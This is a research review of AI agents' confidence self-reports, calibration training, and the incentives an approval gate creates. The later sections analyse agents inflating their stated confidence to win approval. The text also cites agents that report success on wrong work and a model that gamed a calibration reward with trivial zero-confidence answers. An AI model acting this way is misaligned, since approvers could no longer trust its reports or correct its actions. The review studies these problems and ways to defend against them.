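An approver could not have relied on agreement among different companies' models to catch errors. Before the work, GPT, Gemini and Claude all made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Nearly all the shared predictions must have been of success, since Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. The 13% is lower than any of the models' success rates, so the researchers probably counted a shared prediction as correct only if it came true for all three attempts. Even allowing for this strict standard, the agreement mostly reflected shared optimism. When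 the models looked for bugs as reviewers, all three agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

### What an approver would see

Suppose an approver receives 100 of these patches, drawn equally from the three models. The average success rate is 28%, so about 72 would fail. In ordinary review, 72% of failing patches received an estimate of 70% or more. The approver would therefore see about 52 failing patches with estimates that high and about 20 with lower estimates.

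Even if all 28 good patches also had an estimate of 70% or more, only 28 of the 80 high-confidence patches (35%) would work. An approver who accepted all 80 would do little better than one who accepted all 100 patches, of which 28% work. With the bug-finding reviewer, about 32 bad patches would have high confidence, so at most 28 of 60 high-confidence patches (47%) would work.

A stricter threshold wouldn't necessarily help. Most of Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, but only about 20% of those patches worked. An approver who required 90% confidence would accept these patches and, with the database example's scoring of +1 for a success and −9 for a failure, lose an average of 7 points per patch.

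The problem may be worse than these results suggest, because they count work as successful if it passes automated tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that software project maintainers would reject many agent-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that pass such tests (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The agents in that study, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

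### Results from newer models

Newer models have since replaced all three in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for completed runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model MiniMax-M3. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen-3.8 27B, estimated how likely each run was to have succeeded. These estimates are not self-reports, but the task is close to that of the reviewers in the earlier study. The ranges cover the two estimating models.

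| Tasks | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 73% | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.57 to 0.66 |
| Long tasks using written skills (SkillsBench) | 49% | 0.41 to 0.46 | 0.54 to 0.65 |
| Company workflows (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | 39% | 0.49 to 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The estimating models were nearly as confident about the work that mostly failed as about the work that mostly succeeded. If their estimates were too high throughout, their average stated confidence equals the success rate plus the expected calibration error (ECE), which comes to between about 88% and 97% on all three sets. The calibration error was much lower on software problems than on company workflows mostly because the success rate was higher.

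A new model can look better calibrated than an old one because it succeeds more often. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, asked agents to state their confidence at the end of their own runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.18 for its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The success rate rose from 31% to 58%, which could account for most of the improvement. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, also rose from 0.70 to 0.83. A higher success rate doesn't by itself raise the AUROC, so the newer model was probably better at recognizing its failures.

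*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured how well agents predict their success before starting tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. The researchers ran every task 32 times, so they could compare each estimate with the model's success rate on that task. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

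GLM's overconfidence is modest, but its estimates still added little. It succeeded on 73% of the easier set, so stating 73% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.20 or lower. Its own estimates scored slightly worse, at 0.21.

### Silent and visible failures

The results from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues are the best evidence in favor of self-report by agents. Averaged over four models, stated confidence at the end of a run had an AUROC well above chance in all five environments:

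| Environment | AUROC of stated confidence | Does the record of the run reveal failure? |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps) | 0.72 | No, failed runs look clean |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.77 | Mostly not |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 0.90 | Partly |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 0.95 | Yes, the agent runs out of steps |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 0.95 | Yes, the final state usually shows it |

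Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the differences to how visible failure is. In WebShop, 30% to 60% of the records contain the numerical score for the purchase, so an agent can read the result instead of predicting it. Hathidara found that in ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of text games, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86. A high AUROC in such environments may therefore be weak evidence that an agent can judge its own work.

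The 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified is harder to dismiss, since failures there are mostly silent. It is also well above the results of Kaddour and colleagues and of King and colleagues on similar work. Ranking was probably easier, though, because each patch came from a single call to the model instead of a long session, and the problems varied more in difficulty than the harder ones that King and colleagues selected. A small comparison of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash found confidence useful for answering questions but of little value for the same kind of software problem.

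Failure can be even harder to detect in business tasks. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a coding agent working in a company's resource-planning software. A wrong field name or a badly formed request produced an error message, but a poor business decision or a breach of company policy usually didn't. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. Training may encourage this, because coding agents learn from tasks where code that runs and passes its tests counts as success.

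Approval requests are closer to the silent cases, because the approver has to decide before the action has produced any result. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested their own estimator, which uses a record of the agent's past successes and failures. In ALFWorld, its AUROC was at least 0.98 when it could use the completed run, but between 0.76 and 0.85 when it had to predict success from the task alone. An agent asking to compare two databases also has to predict success from the task alone, because it has not yet seen an empty table.

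## How training changes the confidence a model reports

The usual training of today's models never scores their predictions of success, though some researchers have begun to reward models for getting them right.

### Why a reward for correct answers makes guessing pay

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the kinds of output that earned more reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right, a guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favors the guess. With the payoffs of the database example, +1 for a success and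 −9 for a failure, the same guess would lose 8 points on average.

The standard reward depends only on correctness, so a correct answer earns 1 whether the model reports 55% or 99% confidence. Training on this reward directly encourages guessing, but any change in reported confidence is a side effect.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted how often related models declined to answer on two sets of factual questions. An ordinary model with 32 billion parameters declined 2,492 times. A version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, declined 76 times, and a version with further reinforcement learning declined 63 times. Accuracy rose by no more than two percentage points on either set. Most of the drop in declined answers came from imitating R1, whose own training had included reinforcement learning.

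### Are reasoning models better calibrated?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 combinations, the reasoning models did better on all of ECE, Brier score and AUROC. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues) seems to contradict this, concluding that reinforcement learning on checkable answers produces extremely overconfident models. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also found that this kind of training can make confidence less reliable.

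| Study | Comparison | Confidence measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning and ordinary models | Stated after reasoning | Reasoning models better in 33 of 36 settings |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning | Stated after reasoning | ECE fell in all 12 comparisons |
| Damani and colleagues | One model before and after correctness-only training | Stated | ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on the training task, rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on others |
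| Yaldiz and colleagues | Three models before and after correctness-only training | Probability of the final answer token | ECE fell in all 12 comparisons, but confidence stayed near 100% |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | One model before and after correctness-only training | Probe of the model's activations | ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.13 on math, fell on code, logic and science |

The studies conflict mostly because they compared and measured different things. Yoon and colleagues did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. One of their reasoning models had learned only by imitating R1's reasoning, and their experiments suggest that the reasoning text itself improves the confidence figure. On trivia questions, this model had an ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary version, although both answered about 72% correctly. When the researchers cut the alternatives and backtracking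 from its reasoning, leaving only the steps that led to the answer, its ECE rose to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning. Ordinary models' calibration also improved when the prompt included three examples of reasoning that considered alternatives and backtracked.

The count of 33 is a little uncertain because the paper's tables list identical figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on every set of questions. One model's figures may be a copying error.

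Yaldiz and colleagues instead measured the probability of the final answer token after the model had finished reasoning. That probability was already useless before training, because between 95% and 99.9% of the base models' sampled answers had a probability above 0.99. The researchers then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell after reinforcement learning mainly because the models answered more questions correctly while their confidence stayed the same.

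The evidence on how training changes stated confidence is mixed, but the effects are mostly mild. In Zeng and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning on math or code lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on every test set and raised AUROC in nine of the 12 comparisons. Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain these improvements, because on competition math the larger model's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.18 even though its accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

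Damani and colleagues found the clearest harm, the rise in ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 on tasks outside the training domain. But they got the trained model's confidence by adding a sentence after its finished answer. When they had the same model analyze its uncertainty first, its ECE was 0.39, no worse than before training. With two other starting models, training hardly changed ECE outside the training domain.

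Wang, Zuo and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, so their result doesn't measure self-report. On math, the part of the probe's error due to overconfidence was also no larger after training. Correctness-only training thus has no consistent effect on stated confidence, while reasoning beforehand usually improves it. A developer who wants a self-report should let the agent reason first and then ask it for a number, rather than read the figure off the final token.

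### A reward that is highest at the true probability

A developer can also reward the confidence figure directly. Suppose an action succeeds with probability p and the model reports q. Once the outcome is known, the model receives 1 minus the Brier score, which is 1 − (1 − q)² after a success and 1 − q² after a failure. The average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

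so the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The reported confidence, q, affects only the last term. That term is zero when q equals the true probability, p, and lowers the reward for any other q, so the model does best by reporting p. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of being right, and its reward is 1 minus the squared difference between its reported confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Reporting 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for reporting 0.9 and 0.70 for reporting 1. If the reward used the absolute difference instead, reporting a confidence of q would give an average reward of 0.3 + 0.4q, so the model would do best by claiming certainty.

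The proof assumes p is fixed, but a model that also chooses its answer can change p. Under the Brier reward alone, it can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, report 0% confidence and get the full reward of 1. When Damani and colleagues trained a model's whole output on this reward alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but left it with zero accuracy.

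### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), which is p². This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence now gets a reward of 0.

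The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the training questions, so that low confidence was often justified. They trained another copy of the model on math.

| Training and test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
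|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | Correctness only | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Math, tested on math | Correctness only | 73% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 73% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Math, tested on five other sets | Correctness only | 53% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
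| | RLCR | 51% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

Outside the training domain, expected calibration error (ECE) after training is still 0.21 to 0.25, which is large for an approver. Other starting models also showed smaller gains in discrimination, meaning how well reported confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. On HotpotQA, AUROC reached only 0.58 with both OLMo 2 and Qwen3.

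*Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), prevents deliberately wrong answers in a different way. The model answers first, and training then treats that answer as fixed and adjusts only the confidence stated after it. For a stated confidence q, the reward is the logarithmic score, log q if the answer is correct and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. This score is also strictly proper. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia and report substantially better calibration, which carried over to new tasks without further training.

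Holding the answer fixed matters more with the logarithmic score, because its penalty has no upper limit. If a model earns 1 point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score, it scores higher on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score predicted 34% of draws correctly. The logarithmic score did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA.

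Damani and colleagues also took a model that had already learned to answer and used the Brier score to train only its analysis and confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53. The model had mostly learned to report its average success rate, like Agent A in the table of database actions. RLCR, which trains the answer and the confidence together, reached an AUROC of 0.69. Damani and colleagues suggest that training the two together may improve both.

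Wang, Zuo and colleagues had less success with RLCR. They applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from R1, and trained it on math. The model's average ECE on math was 0.19, all of it from overconfidence. On graduate-level science questions, its ECE was 0.52 and only 17% of its answers were correct. A strictly proper reward can therefore leave a model badly overconfident, because the proof identifies the best possible report but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The results don't show that RLCR made stated confidence worse, because the researchers measured the model's confidence before RLCR with a probe instead of asking it.

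### Rewarding an agent's forecast of the final outcome

RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* score confidence in a single answer. Hathidara extended the idea to agents that take many actions. At every step, a Qwen2.5 agent with 7 billion parameters chose an action and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, a Brier reward scored each step's confidence against the attempt's outcome.

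Hathidara first trained on recorded attempts in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a set of text games. The table shows the AUROC of several predictors of eventual success. High token entropy counts as a sign of failure.

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
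| Token entropy after training | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Training also made high confidence a better sign of success. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training.

The untrained agent's confidence reports were slightly better than the first row suggests. The agent often failed to state its confidence in the required format, and Hathidara counted each missing figure as 50%. When it did give a figure, the AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. The WebShop result is imprecise because the test contained only about 20 successful steps.

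Token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments before training, but worse in all three afterwards. This was partly because token entropy became a worse predictor. Training made the agent surer of its wording in general, and in TextWorld and WebShop it became surest on steps that led to failure. In ALFWorld, the untrained agent's token entropy predicted success better than the trained agent's stated confidence did. A developer who monitors token entropy would need to test it again after any such training.

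In ALFWorld and TextWorld, step number and output length alone predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence did. Long attempts tend to fail, so an agent can seem to predict failure just by lowering its confidence as the steps add up. Some of the improvement from training was real, though. After Hathidara controlled statistically for step number and length, the trained agent's confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's were close to 0.5, or chance.

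The agent also trained on its own new attempts in ALFWorld, six per task. Each of four versions of the reward lowered ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The first three steps are a fairer test because so few steps overall belong to successful attempts. About 20% of these early steps led to success, and the step number does little to predict success among them. AUROC on these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The Brier score fell from 0.23 to between 0.14 and 0.16, only slightly better than the score of about 0.16 from always stating 20%.

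Hathidara then separated two abilities that these figures combine: telling easy tasks from hard ones, and telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The agent improved at the first. Before training, in a test using its most likely outputs, it reported exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its confidence at the first step gave some indication of which tasks it would fail. It got no better at the second ability. In TextWorld it did improve at the second during the first three steps, but a comparison with an agent rewarded only for using the right format couldn't establish that the Brier reward was responsible.

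An approver needs the second ability at least as much as the first. The agent in the database example might learn that migration tasks often go wrong and lower its confidence on all of them. That would be useful, but it wouldn't help the approver tell a command that names a disposable database from one that names the production database.

### Training on the outcomes of approved actions

These studies show that developers can improve self-reports when someone observes the outcomes and the reward for the report depends only on its accuracy. Requiring approval makes the first condition harder to meet, because no one observes whether a refused action would have succeeded. If approvers mostly refuse actions with low reported confidence, the agent gets little feedback on the accuracy of its low-confidence reports. Running refused actions on a test copy of the system could provide some of the missing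 feedback.

The Brier reward is also weak where approval decisions need the most precision. If an action's true chance of success is 90%, reporting 99% lowers the expected reward by only 0.09², or 0.0081. Reporting 59% when the true chance is 50% lowers it by the same amount, though an approver with a threshold of 95% would care far more about the first error. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error about nine times as heavily as the second, which makes it better suited to high-stakes approvals, provided that the action stays fixed while the model learns to report. The scale must also be fine enough to express these differences. *Rewarding Doubt* used whole numbers from 0 to 10, which leave nothing between 90% and 100%.

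An agent may earn an additional reward if a confident report also helps it win approval, and even a small reward can outweigh a penalty of 0.0081.

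## Why rewarding approval gives a model reason to overstate its confidence

If training rewards an agent for what it does after approval, the agent benefits from being approved. This reward can conflict with the reward for accuracy. Researchers first studied this conflict in human forecasters.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who must choose between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will book the hall if it is above some threshold. A strictly proper scoring rule would normally make an honest forecast the forecaster's best choice. But this forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains from a booking. When the true chance of rain is just below the threshold, a slight exaggeration gets the hall booked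 and makes the forecast only slightly less accurate.

A year earlier, Othman and Sandholm had shown that forecasters can have a reason to mislead even when they don't care which decision follows. They studied decision makers who choose an option after getting a forecast for each. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) explain in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that nobody sees the outcome of an option not taken, so the forecast about it can't be scored. Suppose a company launches whichever of two products has the better forecast and pays the forecaster 1 minus the Brier score for that product. The forecaster believes that the first has a 60% chance of success and the second 10%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the company launches the first product and the expected payment is 0.76. If the forecaster lowers the first forecast to 5%, the company launches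 the second product and the expected payment rises to 0.91, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict.

The standard remedy is to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being tried. The company must then sometimes launch a product it expects to fail. Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasts against something other than the outcome, such as information the decision maker already has. For approval requests, forecasts could be scored against the runs on a test copy suggested earlier.

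Two papers from 2026 apply Boutilier's model to AI agents. Lovén and Tarkoma work out how an approver should respond to reports it expects to be exaggerated. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, by Lovén, Do and colleagues, argues that the conflict limits what any agent can achieve under this kind of oversight.

### When exaggeration pays

Let p be the true chance that an action succeeds, q the confidence the agent reports, and b the bar, meaning the lowest report that the approver accepts. The training reward adds v, the value of approval, if the approver allows the action. It also subtracts w(q − p)², where (q − p)² is the average Brier penalty for reporting q instead of p, and w is the weight given to accuracy.

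When p is at or above the bar, an honest report wins approval at no cost. When p is below the bar, the agent has two reports to compare:

honest report (q = p): 0

report at the bar (q = b): v − w(b − p)²

A report between p and b loses accuracy without winning approval, and a report above b loses more accuracy than necessary. The agent therefore does better to inflate its confidence when

v > w(b − p)²

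which is the same as saying that p is less than √(v/w) below the bar.

In the database example, the break-even probability was 0.9. Suppose the accuracy weight is 1 and approval is worth 0.0064, whose square root is 0.08. If the approver sets the bar at 0.9, every action with a true chance of at least 0.82 gets approved. With the example's payoffs, approving an action with a true chance of 0.82 loses 0.8 points on average.

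### Raising the bar

An approver who expects this can set the bar at 0.98. The model can then report 98% without a net loss only if the action's true chance of success is at least 90%. At 90%, the expected penalty for overstating is 0.08², or 0.0064, which is exactly what approval is worth. Below 90%, the penalty is larger than that.

| True chance | Bar at 90% | Bar at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | reports 80%, refused | reports 80%, refused |
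| 85% | reports 90%, approved | reports 85%, refused |
| 92% | reports 92%, approved | reports 98%, approved |
| 99% | reports 99%, approved | reports 99%, approved |

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a raised bar of this kind sorts actions perfectly under any strictly proper score, as long as approval isn't worth too much. The right bar depends on the score, the break-even probability and the ratio v/w, but not on how common good and bad actions are.

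The approver needs to know v/w, which comes from the agent's training. If v/w were really 0.0144, a bar of 98% would let through actions with a true chance of 86%. If it were 0.0016, the same bar would block good actions with chances between 90% and 94%.

The raised bar also hides differences an approver may want to see. Every action with a true chance between 90% and 98% is now reported as 98%. Given the dry run described earlier, with its penalty of 0.2, nearly all of these actions would be worth checking first, but an approver who took the 98% literally would narrowly prefer to skip the check. Lovén and Tarkoma regard inflation as harmless when the report only settles a yes-or-no decision, but harmful when someone uses the number itself, as when a clinician reads a triage score.

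The bar can't rise above 100%, because no report can. With an accuracy weight of 1, a model loses 0.01 by claiming certainty about an action that has a 90% chance of success. If the break-even probability is also 90% and approval is worth more than 0.01 to the model, even a bar of 100% lets through some actions below break-even, so no bar works. In general, a bar can work only if approval is worth no more than (1 − break-even)² times the accuracy weight. This limit falls quickly as higher stakes raise the break-even probability, from 0.25 at a break-even of 0.5 to 0.0001 at 0.99.

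The logarithmic score has no such limit, because it imposes an infinite penalty when the agent claims certainty and the action fails. If the break-even probability is 0.9 and an approval is worth 0.1, which is ten times the Brier limit, a bar of about 98.3% would sort the actions correctly. For such a bar to work, the agent would have to report its confidence to fractions of a percentage point.

When no confidence threshold works, Lovén and Tarkoma suggest approving only a random share of requests. If approval is worth 0.02 to the model, the approver could allow half of the actions for which the model claims 100% confidence. Claiming certainty would then gain the model 0.01 on average, which is worthwhile only if its actual confidence is at least 90%. But the approver would also refuse half of the good actions, which would be hard to justify to someone whose site is down.

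### Gradual and hidden thresholds

People rarely apply an exact cutoff. Suppose instead that the chance of approval, A(q), rises smoothly with reported confidence. The agent's average reward is v·A(q) − w(q − p)², and setting its derivative to zero gives

q − p = v·A′(q) / 2w

where A′(q) is how steeply the chance of approval rises. If it rises steadily from zero at 80% confidence to certainty at 100%, the slope is 5. With approval still worth 0.0064, the agent inflates its reports by 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The approver could simply subtract that amount.

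But a rule this gentle makes poor decisions. It approves an action with an 85% chance about a third of the time and refuses one with a 95% chance about a sixth of the time. The main argument of Lovén and Tarkoma's paper is that whenever a threshold exists that sorts perfectly, the approver's best rule is never a straight line, and the rules that do sort perfectly make many agents report the same inflated figure. The best rule can still rise gradually. In the example, the chance of approval could stay at zero up to 94% confidence and then rise steadily to 100% at 98%, but any rule with a gentler slope would make mistakes.

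Boutilier points out that concealing the decision rule weakens the incentive to misreport without removing it. Concealment could help where the break-even probability differs between actions. Suppose it varies evenly between 80% and 100%, depending on backups and business needs that the agent can't see. The agent then faces the equivalent of the gradual rule, so it overstates its confidence by about 1.6 points. The approver can subtract 1.6 points and compare the result with the break-even probability for that action. The benefit is smaller if the agent can guess the stakes, for example because the command includes the name of a production database.

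### Canceling the value of approval

Boutilier's main solution is to pay the forecaster a normal score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The mayor would deduct the family's benefit from the forecaster's fee each time the hall got the booking. The benefit and the deduction cancel, which leaves only the reward for accuracy.

For an AI agent, the developer would subtract v from the reward whenever the approver allowed an action. Lovén and Tarkoma show that any reward scheme that keeps reports honest in their model amounts to a proper score minus exactly this deduction. Where a raised bar exists, the deduction doesn't improve approval decisions, but it does provide honest confidence reports to anyone who needs them. The developer has to make the deduction because an approver can't change a reward that was fixed in training.

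The deduction also has to be accurate. If the developer subtracts 0.0060 when approval is worth 0.0064, the remaining 0.0004 still offsets the score lost by inflating confidence by 2 points, because the square root of 0.0004 is 0.02. Underestimating the value of approval by about 6% leaves a quarter of the original 8 points of inflation. Boutilier derives general limits on misreporting that contain the same square root.

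### How many outcomes reveal inflation

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in actions that succeed only 80% of the time. Over 20 actions, it would average 16 successes, while an agent whose 90% reports were accurate would average 18. But the first agent would still get 18 or more about 21% of the time, and the second would get 16 or fewer about 13% of the time, so 20 outcomes are too few to tell them apart reliably.

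Lovén and colleagues use a general inequality to find a number of outcomes that is always enough. If the approver accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest agent and a 5% risk of missing an inflating one, the number is

2 × ln(1/0.05) / 0.1² ≈ 600

This bound holds for any success rate. Outcomes vary less when the success rate is near 90%, and a standard normal approximation then gives about 130 outcomes. Both estimates grow with the inverse square of the inflation, so detecting 5 points takes roughly four times as many outcomes as detecting 10. An approver who learns the outcomes of ten comparable actions a day would need between two weeks and two months to detect 10 points, and would have to start counting again with a new version of the model.

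Overstated confidence is easier to detect when the agent claims certainty, because a single failure disproves the claim. If the actions it calls certain actually succeed 90% of the time, checking 29 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

Strategic inflation can also show up in the pattern of reports before it shows up in outcomes. In the example with a bar of 90%, no reports would fall between 82% and 90%, and many would be exactly 90%. Since models may favor round numbers anyway, a better test is to change the bar and see whether the cluster moves with it. Outcomes alone can't be used to tell exaggeration from honest overestimation, because the agent fails just as often either way.

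### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent cannot be fully helpful, fully calibrated and fully autonomous at once if the best action for some tasks has a true chance of success below the bar for approval. They call this main result a trilemma. A fully helpful agent always selects the action with the highest task reward, a fully calibrated agent always reports the true chance of success, and a fully autonomous agent gets approval for everything it proposes.

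The proof is short because an honest report can't meet a threshold higher than the action's chance of success. Suppose the best command has an 85% chance of success and approval requires 90%. The agent can propose it, report 85% and accept a refusal, which sacrifices autonomy. It can report 90%, which sacrifices calibration. Or it can propose a safer action, such as running the comparison on a copy of the database, and honestly report 95%, which sacrifices helpfulness as the researchers define it.

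The impossibility is less troubling than it sounds, because oversight is working when an agent honestly reports 85% confidence and the approver refuses. The definition of helpfulness is also odd, since it gives full credit for selecting the best command even if the approver refuses it. If the task reward accounted for possible damage, the safer comparison might be the most helpful action. The incentive to inflate confidence is a more important result, and it doesn't depend on the trilemma.

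The proof also relies on this strict meaning of calibration. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility disappears under the usual meaning, which compares reports with success rates over many actions. Agent A in the earlier table reported 80% for everything. If the bar for approval were 75%, it could propose the best action every time, win approval for all of them and stay perfectly calibrated. A low expected calibration error therefore doesn't rule out this behavior.

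The model also assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success, which real agents estimate badly. If p is the agent's own estimate, the inequality still describes the incentive, but raising the bar then corrects only deliberate exaggeration. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents were overconfident, but no approval was at stake, so this is not evidence that AI models respond to the incentive.

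### An experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. The model produced 32 answers to each task in each of five runs. A program then selected one answer from a group of between 1 and 32, choosing the highest value of

−w × (confidence − outcome)² + v if confidence is at or above the bar

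The outcome was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the program had access to which answers were correct. Six group sizes, six ratios of v to w, three bars and five runs make 540 configurations.

With groups of 32, the Brier score of the selected answers was 41% worse with the largest approval bonus than with no bonus. With a bar of 70%, about 66% of the answers selected for tasks below the bar had confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% without selection. Random selection didn't produce this cluster. Without the bonus, selection improved the Brier score by half. The pattern also appeared with two other open 9-billion-parameter models, Gemma 2 and Yi.

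These results follow almost directly from the selection rule, because a program that awards extra points for confidence above 70% will tend to pick answers with confidence above 70%. No model was trained, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to inflate its confidence. The smallest bonus was also large. It was 0.25 times the accuracy weight, about 39 times the 0.0064 in the example, and would justify raising a report from 20% to 70%.

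The experiment didn't measure self-report either. Lovén and colleagues used token probabilities because stated confidence had been useless in an earlier version, where it was 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest. They suggest that this is the inflation their theory describes, but they don't rely on that interpretation. A simpler explanation is that small instruction-tuned models often state near-maximum confidence even when nothing depends on it.

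### Commitment and role separation

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which limit the agent's autonomy to keep it helpful and calibrated. With "commitment", the developer decides in advance which actions the agent may take alone in which situations. The agent must hand everything else to a competent person or a stronger system, and a verifier blocks any departure from the plan. This works only if the verifier can enforce honest reports. The researchers assume that it can, and acknowledge that the agent's incentives wouldn't produce honesty by themselves. The remedy also loses much of its value if the person who receives the difficult cases approves them without much thought.

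With "role separation", one component chooses the action and another, the critic, reports confidence in it. The developer trains the critic only for accuracy, so approval doesn't affect its reward. Honest reporting then earns the critic the most reward without any enforcement, provided the critic has as much information about the action's chances of success as the component that proposed it.

Small errors by the critic can matter more than its score indicates. If its estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points, its Brier score worsens by only 0.0025, but it can wrongly approve many actions whose true chance of success is within a few points of the bar. In general, the number of these mistakes grows in proportion to the error, while the Brier score worsens with the square of the error. A developer should therefore test how often the critic approves bad actions near the bar instead of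 relying on its average score.

### Whether a deployed model has anything to gain

If training rewards completed tasks and a model can complete them only with approval, training will favor reports that win approval, whether or not the model wants anything. One objection is that a deployed model may gain nothing from approval, since its parameters usually stay fixed while it works. Lovén and colleagues answer that the payoffs describe the training process, and that the model doesn't have to calculate them.

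This reply is plausible, but it applies only when approval during training depends on the agent's stated confidence. A developer can avoid rewarding overstated confidence by training the agent to report its confidence where no approval depends on the figure, then deploying it with its parameters fixed. Later training on records of which requests people had approved could reintroduce the incentive.

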